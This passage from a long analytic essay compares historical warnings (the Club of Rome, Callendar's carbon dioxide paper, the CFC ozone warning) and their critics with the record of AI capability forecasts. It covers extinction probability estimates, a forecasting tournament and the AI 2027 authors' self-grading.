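That is the main problem with the later comparisons. In 2008 Graham Turner, a physicist at Australia's national science agency, compared thirty years of data with three of the book's scenarios and found that the standard run fitted best. In 2021 Gaya Herrington, an analyst at the accounting firm KPMG, compared newer data with four scenarios and found that two fitted best. In one, the world starts with twice the resources, and pollution eventually causes a collapse. In the other, rapid technical progress leads to a milder decline. News reports said that an MIT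 forecast of collapse was on schedule.

Up to about 2020, however, these scenarios hardly differ. They all show population, industry and pollution rising, as they did in reality, so the comparisons tested the part of the model that nobody disputed. Titotal's six curves through METR's data are similarly hard to tell apart over the period already observed. The original standard run can be tested on one point, because its industrial output per person peaks around 2015. World output per person has kept growing, which counts against that run but not against the version with twice the resources.

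The other reason for the dispute is disagreement over whether the book made a forecast at all. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, by eoinaldo, quotes the climate scientist Johan Rockström praising Dennis Meadows for always emphasizing that "you were not doing any predictions". The team did say that its runs showed only general tendencies, but it also called collapse the most probable result of continued growth, which is a conditional prediction. Growth has continued for more than fifty of the forecast's hundred years. The critics have been right so far, and their objections to the model's equations would have been sound even if the collapse had come.

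### A steam engineer against the meteorologists

Callendar was an English steam expert who studied the weather in his spare time. In February 1938 he told the Royal Meteorological Society that human activity was already warming the Earth. Callendar (1938) wrote in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* that people had added about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in fifty years, and that about three quarters of it had stayed there. He used measurements of how the gas absorbs heat to calculate that it was warming the Earth by 0.003°C a year. He then averaged readings from 147 weather stations by hand and found that the land had warmed about twice as fast, so he attributed roughly half the warming to carbon dioxide.

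He thought a little warming would help northern farmers and delay the next ice age, so he wasn't predicting a catastrophe. But if the experts had accepted his argument, the world would have known about the greenhouse problem decades earlier.

Callendar began his paper by saying that few specialists would admit that people could have "any influence upon phenomena of so vast a scale". The Society printed its members' comments after the paper, and most were more specific than that general doubt. The table compares the comments with what scientists later found.

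| Critic | Objection | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| George Simpson | Moving air carries heat too, so nobody can calculate temperatures from radiation alone | Correct, but models that include moving air still warm |
| George Simpson | The joint rise of carbon dioxide and temperature was "rather a coincidence" | Largely correct for that period |
| David Brunt | Temperatures had changed as much in the eighteenth century | Natural variation did cause much of the early warming |
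| C. E. P. Brooks | Changes in air circulation could explain the warming, which was about ten times as great in the Arctic, and carbon dioxide couldn't do that | Strong Arctic warming is now a recognized effect of greenhouse gases |
| J. H. Coste | Old measurements of carbon dioxide were unreliable | Many were, but ice cores support the ones Callendar selected |
| L. H. G. Dines | The warming might be a chance variation | The rise was real, though much of it was natural |

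Simpson, one of Britain's leading meteorologists, also suggested that non-specialists didn't appreciate how the atmosphere works. Perkowitz (2021), in *The climate-change outsider*, reads this as dismissing Callendar for being an amateur. Callendar's temperature record has held up well. Hawkins and Jones (2013), in *On increasing global temperatures*, compared it with a modern reconstruction based on up to 2,000 stations and found a year-to-year correlation of 0.81.

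Two older objections did more damage than anything said at the meeting. Weart (2018), in *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect*, traces the first to the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström. In 1900, Ångström had an assistant send heat radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide and then remove a third of the gas. The amount of radiation that got through hardly changed. It seemed that the carbon dioxide in the air already blocked all the radiation it could, and that water vapour blocked the same wavelengths, so adding more carbon dioxide would make no difference.

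The measurement was slightly off, but the larger mistake was to treat the atmosphere as a single slab. Heat escapes to space from the thin, dry air high up. Adding carbon dioxide there raises the level from which heat escapes, and the colder air at that height gives off less heat. The Earth then warms until the outgoing heat balances the sunlight again. This happens even if the air near the ground blocks all the heat from the surface. Arrhenius had argued along these lines in 1901, but other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood him.

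The second objection was that the oceans, which hold fifty times as much carbon as the air, would absorb the extra carbon dioxide. Callendar answered that only a thin surface layer touches the air and that the deep water would take thousands of years to turn over, but nobody in 1938 knew the real rate.

Weart thinks that the scientists who dismissed Callendar "were reasoning well enough". The physics was too poorly known to show how much difference more carbon dioxide would make, and natural causes had produced most of the warming up to 1940. They would have been right to make only the undercutting objection that Callendar hadn't proved his case, but many went further and claimed that the danger didn't exist. In 1941 a US Weather Bureau publication stated that "no probable increase in atmospheric CO2 could materially affect" the balance of radiation. In 1948 a respected expert wrote that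 the carbon cycle could cope with all the carbon from fossil fuels.

Their doubts about Callendar's calculation didn't support that claim. Physicists had known since 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Arrhenius had calculated that doubling it would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C, and in 1931 the American physicist E. O. Hulburt got about 4°C. Each calculation had faults, but someone who distrusted all three still had no good reason to think substantial warming was extremely unlikely. The experts' confidence came instead from a widespread belief that nature keeps itself in balance.

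Callendar thought something like this lay behind the resistance. In 1960 he privately listed reasons why some meteorologists disliked the theory. All Our Yesterdays' *November 19, 1960* (2023) reproduces the list from a biography by James Fleming. The first reason was that people who knew how complex climate is thought it impossible that a single factor could change it worldwide, and the last was that the meteorologists "did not think of it themselves!"

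New observations settled the specific objections in the 1950s, mostly thanks to military funding. Better instruments showed that carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb radiation in separate fine lines of the spectrum, with gaps that let radiation through. Computers made it possible to calculate what happens in each layer of the atmosphere. The oceanographer Roger Revelle found that the chemistry of seawater prevents the ocean surface from retaining most of the carbon dioxide it absorbs, and in 1959 two meteorologists in Sweden clearly explained the implications.

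The temperature record was much less helpful. Climate Lab Book (2013) notes that land temperatures fell slightly until about 1975, very likely because particles from burning the same fuel reflected sunlight. Anyone who checked Callendar's forecast after thirty years would therefore have concluded that it was wrong.

By the end of the century he was right about the direction and much too low on the amount. Anderson, Hawkins and Jones, in *CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming*, report that he had predicted 0.16°C of warming by 2000, when the actual figure was about 0.6°C. They then fitted a formula to his results:

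change in temperature (°C) = 2.28 × ln(carbon dioxide in parts per million ÷ 100) − 2.50

Doubling the carbon dioxide adds 2.28 × ln 2, or about 1.6°C. When Anderson and his co-authors put in the greenhouse gases and particles that people actually emitted, the formula gave 0.52°C for the twentieth century. So Callendar's equations were fairly good, and most of his error came from his assumptions about emissions. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, explain that he assumed constant emissions, but they have grown exponentially. The experts had found many flaws in the paper, but the one that most affected the forecast led Callendar to underestimate the warming.

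### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans and refrigerators because the gases react with almost nothing. The British scientist James Lovelock had measured them in air over the Atlantic and written in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

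Molina and Rowland asked where the gases would end up. Since nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, they drift upwards for decades until they reach the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. The chlorine (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom, which can then react again. A single atom can destroy about 100,000 molecules of ozone before another reaction removes it. Molina and Rowland soon estimated that if production stayed at its current level, the world would eventually lose roughly 7 to 13% of its ozone, though nobody had yet observed any loss.

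A representative of DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress later that year that the hypothesis was "purely speculative", the same words that Hattiangadi uses about self-improving machines. It was true that there was no direct evidence of damage. But Molina and Rowland had inferred the danger from measured reaction rates and from the known behaviour of gases, and the objection didn't address any of those steps. The British meteorologist Richard Scorer toured the United States in 1975 arguing, among other things, that the atmosphere was far too robust for people to damage it with spray cans. Callendar had heard much the same thing. (The industry had a financial interest in doubt, and paid for Scorer's tour, but an interested critic can still have a good argument.)

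Other objections were specific enough for scientists to check. One was that volcanoes and sea spray put far more chlorine into the air than CFCs do. They do, but most of that chlorine dissolves in water, and rain washes it out before it reaches the stratosphere. Rowland and Molina themselves raised a better objection in 1976, when they realized that chlorine nitrate could lock up much of the chlorine from CFCs in a harmless form. This lowered the predicted ozone loss, and the US National Academy of Sciences delayed its report to account for it.

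The Academy's estimates of the eventual loss then rose and fell as laboratories remeasured the reactions. It gave about 7% in 1976, about 16% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984. A skeptic could fairly have said that estimates that changed so much deserved little trust. A skeptic could also easily have concluded from the fall across the last three figures that the problem was going away.

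In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. The models had forecast a loss of a few per cent over many decades, mainly at a height of about 40 kilometres, but the ozone hole had opened within about ten years and at half that height. NASA's satellite had measured the low values too, but its software had flagged them as possible errors.

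The models had left out chemical reactions on the icy clouds that form over Antarctica in winter. On these clouds, chlorine nitrate reacts with another harmless compound and releases its chlorine in a form that sunlight activates in spring. Chlorine nitrate, which had lowered the forecast in 1976, therefore helped cause the hole. This was a clear case of structural model error. Someone who had understood the models' weakness in 1984 would have had good reason to widen the range of possible losses in both directions, but no reason to lower the estimate.

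Governments acted before scientists had fully established the cause. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve production, and later amendments ended it almost entirely. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, and the Antarctic hole should close around 2066, according to a 2022 United Nations assessment.

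### Hindsight, and warnings that prevent what they predict

The four cases are easier to compare side by side.

| Warning | Main grounds for rejecting it | Did the critics offer an alternative? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass famine in the 1970s (Ehrlich, 1968) | Broad but definite: scarcity raises prices, which brings new supply | Yes, raw materials would get no dearer | No mass famine, and long-run metal prices stayed flat |
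| Collapse within 100 years (*The Limits to Growth*, 1972) | Specific: untested equations, no continuing technical progress | Partly, in altered runs and a later estimate by Nordhaus | Growth has continued, with half the period still to come |
| Warming from carbon dioxide (Callendar, 1938) | Mostly specific, with a generic belief in nature's balance | Partly, natural changes in circulation | About four times the warming he forecast for 2000 |
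| Ozone loss from CFCs (Molina and Rowland, 1974) | Both: "speculative", a robust atmosphere, natural chlorine | Mostly not | A hole that no model predicted, then a ban |

The last column does not give a success rate. These cases are famous because one side turned out to be spectacularly right or wrong, and picking two of each kind guarantees a score of about one half. Thousands of warnings that experts correctly dismissed survive only in old journals, as do many that came partly true without anyone noticing. Nobody appears to have run a fair test, which would take every warning published in, say, 1974, classify the objections to each before looking up what happened, and then count the results.

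Knowing the outcome also changes how we judge the objections. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who were told that a particular outcome had happened rated it as more likely than others did, even when asked to judge as if they didn't know. Simpson's remark about a coincidence seems complacent now that we know the Earth warmed, but it was largely correct for the period he was discussing. Ehrlich's forecast likewise seems absurd now that we know about the high-yielding wheat, although many well-informed people shared his fears in 1968.

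Warnings can also change the outcome. Molina and Rowland's forecast assumed that CFC production would continue, but it stopped. The slow recovery of the ozone layer therefore isn't evidence that they exaggerated, but it can't confirm their long-term figures either. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists used a newer model to simulate a world in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, two thirds of the world's ozone disappeared by 2065, though nobody can now test that result.

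A forecaster who claims to have prevented a predicted catastrophe should be able to name the action that prevented it and show that this action affected the cause given in the forecast. The ozone case passes this test, because governments banned CFCs and the measured chlorine in the stratosphere then began to fall. The claim is stronger if parts of the forecast came true before anyone acted, as when balloon instruments found the predicted chlorine compound, ClO, in the stratosphere in 1976. Ehrlich's case fails both tests, because the better harvests came from breeding work that was under way before he wrote, and the famines he predicted had not begun.

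People also act on warnings that turn out to be wrong, and a history of only ignored warnings would leave out the harm this causes. During India's state of emergency in the mid-1970s, officials sterilized millions of people, many under pressure, while foreign lenders and experts were pressing the country to slow its population growth. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh has traced China's one-child policy in part to Song Jian, a missile scientist who came across population models in the style of the Club of Rome on a trip to Europe in the late 1970s.

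### Which objections did best?

The most successful objections named something the forecaster had left out and explained which way it would shift the result. Simon pointed to prices, and the Sussex group pointed to continuing technical progress. Both therefore had reason to consider the forecast less likely to come true, as well as to trust the argument for it less. Neither needed a full rival model, but both came close to making a forecast of their own because they had committed to a direction.

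Specific objections could still be wrong. Ångström's experiment was very specific, yet it misled meteorologists for half a century. Brooks had a definite rival explanation and cited the strong warming of the Arctic as evidence against Callendar, although such warming is what a greenhouse effect produces. Simon's mechanism would have been useless against the ozone warning, since the damage didn't show up in any price that a spray-can maker had to pay.

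The generic objection that such things are too complicated to predict accurately was right about all four forecasts. Ehrlich's dates were wrong, the standard run put the peak of industry too early, Callendar's figure for 2000 was about a quarter of the real one, and the ozone models did not predict the hole at all. But most people who raised this objection concluded that there was little to worry about, when two of the forecasts had understated the danger and only two had overstated it, at least so far.

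Another advantage of specific objections was that they could be tested. No measurement could have disproved Scorer's feeling that the atmosphere was robust. But the meteorologists who distrusted Callendar's carbon dioxide figures had said what evidence would change their minds, though they thought gathering it might take decades of careful measurement. Charles David Keeling began measuring the gas in the clean air of Antarctica and Hawaii in the late 1950s, and after two years he could report that its concentration was rising.

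## How have AI forecasts and their skeptics fared so far?

AI forecasters and some of their skeptics have made checkable predictions, and many of the dates have now passed. It is less clear whether the results should change anyone's credence in a catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI risk has no usable reference class, think that even a good forecasting record on other questions cannot make an extinction forecast trustworthy.

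### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, though they don't mind people making them as an academic exercise and accept that one-off events can have probabilities. A government that restricts the release of open AI models, for example, burdens people and owes them a justification. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction caused by AI.

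Induction from past cases needs a suitable reference class. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasting for decades, thinks induction can work even for events that look unique. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, could have been classed as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. For AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

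The second is deduction from a theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers can estimate how often large impacts occur by extrapolating from thousands of recorded small ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters start from a guess at how many computations the human brain performs, but even if the guess were correct, they could not infer from it whether people would stay in control.

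That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which we might trust if the forecaster had often been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ only slightly, on about one event in a hundred. Call the 1% floor ε. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, which grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, their average scores differ by roughly ε². Luck makes an average over N events vary by about √(0.1 ÷ N), so we could detect the difference only when N is around 1 ÷ ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, we would need about a trillion.

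This is right for a random mixture of questions, but a test of unlikely events alone would need far fewer. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a probability of one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if the forecaster's figures were right, the probability of that would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So we can identify people who habitually exaggerate small risks if they have answered enough questions about them. We still couldn't tell whether the habit extends to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that skill may not transfer between very different subjects. For example, we wouldn't prepare for an alien landing just because someone with an excellent record on elections predicted one within a year.

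They also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Their less convincing argument is that the logarithmic scoring rule heavily penalizes anyone who gives a very low probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster will supposedly report the top of their range. But someone equally torn between 0.1% and 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 5.05%, rather than 10%, and the average is also the probability they should give.

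Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That may be a good rule for governments, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to believe. A reader commenting on the essay objected that uncertainty means the risk could be higher as well as lower. The essay also asserts that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, but someone who thinks nobody can estimate this risk is in a poor position to say what would increase it. The essay leaves the evidence needed for its assertion to a sequel.

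Another reader helped the skeptics' case by pointing out that it isn't clear how much safety work an AI forecast should assume. We can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody does anything about them. We can't do the same for AI, because without human activity there would be no AI, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. Forecasters can partly answer this by stating what they assume, as Christiano does when he says "coin flip" for development at full speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND Corporation review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), offers a third reply, that military planners prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing how likely they are. This reply is about how to act and doesn't address whether to believe the forecast.

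### A tournament that changed few minds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and Tetlock was one of its organizers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the most elaborate and best executed exercise of its kind. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on questions up to about two years ahead, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They made forecasts and then debated them in writing, in teams. Since the organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to see who was right, they paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and also accurately predicted what other participants would say.

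The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall medians below, and Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gives those for AI.

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

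In percentage points, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. The AI experts disagreed even more among themselves. Their median was 3%, but a quarter of them gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Those two figures differ by a factor of 48, whereas the medians of the two groups differed by a factor of eight.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's view, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The format may have been part of the reason. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described slow written threads among a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One spent about ninety minutes on a single forecast and often waited more than a week for a response,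 by which time the details were no longer fresh in memory. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

But the institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the skeptical group at 0.12%. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of these disagreements came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

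These estimates have other weaknesses. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people work on AI risk. Experts willing to spend months debating whether humanity faces catastrophe may also be unusually open to the idea. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the question used odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. An institute employee guessed that the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already thought through their views and the superforecasters were more used to thinking about probabilities. But a much smaller effect could still account for an eightfold gap.

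### Who expected too little?

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the two groups' forecasts. The groups gave the following probabilities to the AI results that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
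|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were also less worried about extinction, missed by more. Each of the four results was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. Together, the results would favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the true factor is much smaller because fast progress in language models raises all the scores at once.

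The experts may also have done better on the AI questions partly because they expect more of technology in general. That optimism made them less accurate than superforecasters on two other questions in the same tournament. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters said $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

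Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters, who had studied the subject, were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The trend rule's performance counts against the skeptical claim that nobody can extrapolate. But many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, on which such rules naturally do well.

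The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. This result gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% because they are better at forecasting, or the experts' 3% because they anticipated AI progress.

People who already expected very fast progress did better over a single year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, scored a survey in which 421 people, most of whom worked in AI or had studied it, forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

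| Measure | End of 2024 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
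| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | about $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median benchmark forecasts were mostly close, with errors in both directions. The largest surprise was revenue. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct figure, the highest growth rate most of them used, would have given only $19 billion. Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than the rest, though Epoch AI found that the difference could easily be due to chance.

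Some bolder forecasts for 2025 failed. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public statements, includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of the year, which it grades "mostly false". It also includes the programmer Victor Taelin's offer to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have an algorithm as good as he was at proving theorems in a proof assistant, but the company did not produce one. Both men had set short deadlines with little room for delay, so a single year was a fair test of their claims.

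Over a longer period and a wider range of people, the errors were mostly underestimates. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

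A finding from November 2026 points the same way. METR, which had access to internal data, concluded that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because AI was helping with research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR for much of the conclusion. The finding also covers only well-specified tasks, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work.

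*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a skeptic's forecast, calls *AI 2027* "way off" and makes predictions that others can check. One is that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027. If METR is right, that prediction is somewhat doubtful, although the skeptic could reasonably say that speeding up human researchers isn't yet self-improvement.

### The *AI 2027* authors revise and grade themselves

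The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has probably published more about its own mistakes than anyone else in the debate. On AXRP, Eli Lifland explained that the scenario's dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the dates in both the scenario and the model he had built. He had added time for unknown flaws in the model, and he now thinks he was right to do so.

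Their more recent forecasts concern a slightly weaker milestone, the "automated coder". An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Their expected dates moved later during 2025. In December they published a new model, with medians for this milestone of late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), these had moved earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

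Newer models had kept to the fast trend on METR's graph, and both men shortened their estimates of its current doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier if the time horizon doubles every four months. Revising in both directions is a good sign in a forecaster, since someone who always revises the same way should have revised further the first time. But a median that moves by a year and a half within about three months can't have been very firm.

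In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again, in what remains its latest full update. It now also extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers and how much money AI companies earn. The simplest version of the first method assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo puts the present speed-up at 2, the speed-up needed at 20 and the doubling time at 5 months. The speed-up minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. But he regards 1.04, from a study by METR, as roughly the lowest plausible value for the present speed-up. Growth from 0.04 to 19 takes almost nine doublings, or 44 months, and gives a date in 2030.

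All three methods lead to similar dates, which the authors find encouraging. I give this less weight than they do, because they chose the inputs to all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored figures that matched their existing views. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%.

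In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The scenario also put its leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap was at most about two months.

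The 65% depends on how they took the average. They averaged within each category of prediction first, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and they thought a simple average would give that subject too much influence. This made their own grade worse, since averaging the fifteen predictions individually would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%.

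*AI 2027* also lost marks because it overestimated how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. Sarma and colleagues describe a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The forecasters hadn't known about this trial when they published. They later lowered their estimate for early 2025, and by their revised figures AI's help only reached the level they had first assumed at the end of the year. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project wrote that this arguably made the grading too harsh.

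By August they estimated the pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. They considered the section on mid-2026 less accurate because, as far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort. Their largest numerical error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI, a mistake also made by respondents to the survey that Epoch AI scored. Skeptics who thought 2027 was too early for an automated coder may still be right, but the past eighteen months have given less support to the view that the whole scenario was fantasy.

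The authors chose these tests and graded themselves, and they are well known partly because an earlier forecast did well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, recalls that in 2021 Kokotajlo described the next five years of AI with remarkable success. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, and both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that never came. The record is impressive, but many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and the posts that were wrong tend to be forgotten.

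### How far ahead does forecasting skill reach?

Most of these forecasts covered one to three years. There is much less evidence on longer-range forecasts, and hardly any of it concerns AI. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and three co-authors examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. On subjects where specialists had no advantage even in the short run, accuracy also fell faster as the forecast period lengthened.

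Long-range expert forecasts therefore can't be trusted or dismissed as a general rule. Their accuracy declines faster on some subjects than on others, and nobody has measured the rate for AI. Nuclear proliferation and borders also had long histories by 1988, and forecasters could expect most countries to stay as they were. Assuming little change is a much worse starting point for AI, whose main measures double within months.

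The existing record of long-range AI forecasts is poor. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts' predictions closely resembled both non-experts' predictions and earlier ones that had already failed. Nobody can yet score a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most economically valuable work) because it hasn't arrived by any agreed definition. Forecasters who are well calibrated about next year's benchmark scores may not be well calibrated over longer periods. AI researchers know the subject but usually aren't trained forecasters, while superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but usually aren't AI experts. The review finds no evidence for how much weight each group should get.

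Its authors do trust one pattern. Surveys of researchers, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. In one large survey, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 within a year. But the dates are extremely sensitive to the question. The same researchers put the full automation of labor at 2116, and different wordings of a single definition can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years. The methods also aren't independent, since the people behind them read each other's forecasts and watch the same models improve. I take the shift mainly as evidence that people expected too little in the past, and not as a separate reason to believe the new dates. (The review has an odd connection with its subject, since language models did most of the drafting and its human authors directed, checked and revised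 the text.)

### What does the record test?

A forecast of an AI takeover by some date combines two estimates:

P(takeover by the date) = P(AI capable of it by the date) × P(takeover by the date, given such AI)

Benchmark scores, revenue and METR's measurements provide evidence about the first factor but little about the second. Their effect on a skeptic therefore depends on which factor made the skeptic's estimate low.

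Suppose two skeptics each put the chance of an AI takeover by 2035 at 0.4%. The first thought there was a 4% chance of sufficiently capable AI by then, and a 10% chance of a takeover if it arrived. The second thought capable AI was 80% likely but had only a 0.5% chance of leading to a takeover. Recent progress persuades the first skeptic that capable AI is also 80% likely. If nothing else changes, the first skeptic's estimate should rise twentyfold, to 8%, while the second has no reason to change theirs. A critic who objected only that nobody can predict AI can't tell whether to raise their estimate like the first skeptic or keep it like the second.

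The organizers found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-range indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI, which helps explain why accuracy in the tournament was not correlated with views on extinction. When two groups expect nearly the same things over the next few years, scoring those forecasts can't show which group is right about 2100. The lack of correlation is therefore only weak evidence that short-range skill is irrelevant to judging long-range risk.

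Some short-range questions concern the danger more directly. The survey scored by Epoch AI asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would go from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that models could give meaningful help to people without expertise. But the rating describes what a model could help somebody do, not whether anyone will do it or whether others will stop them.

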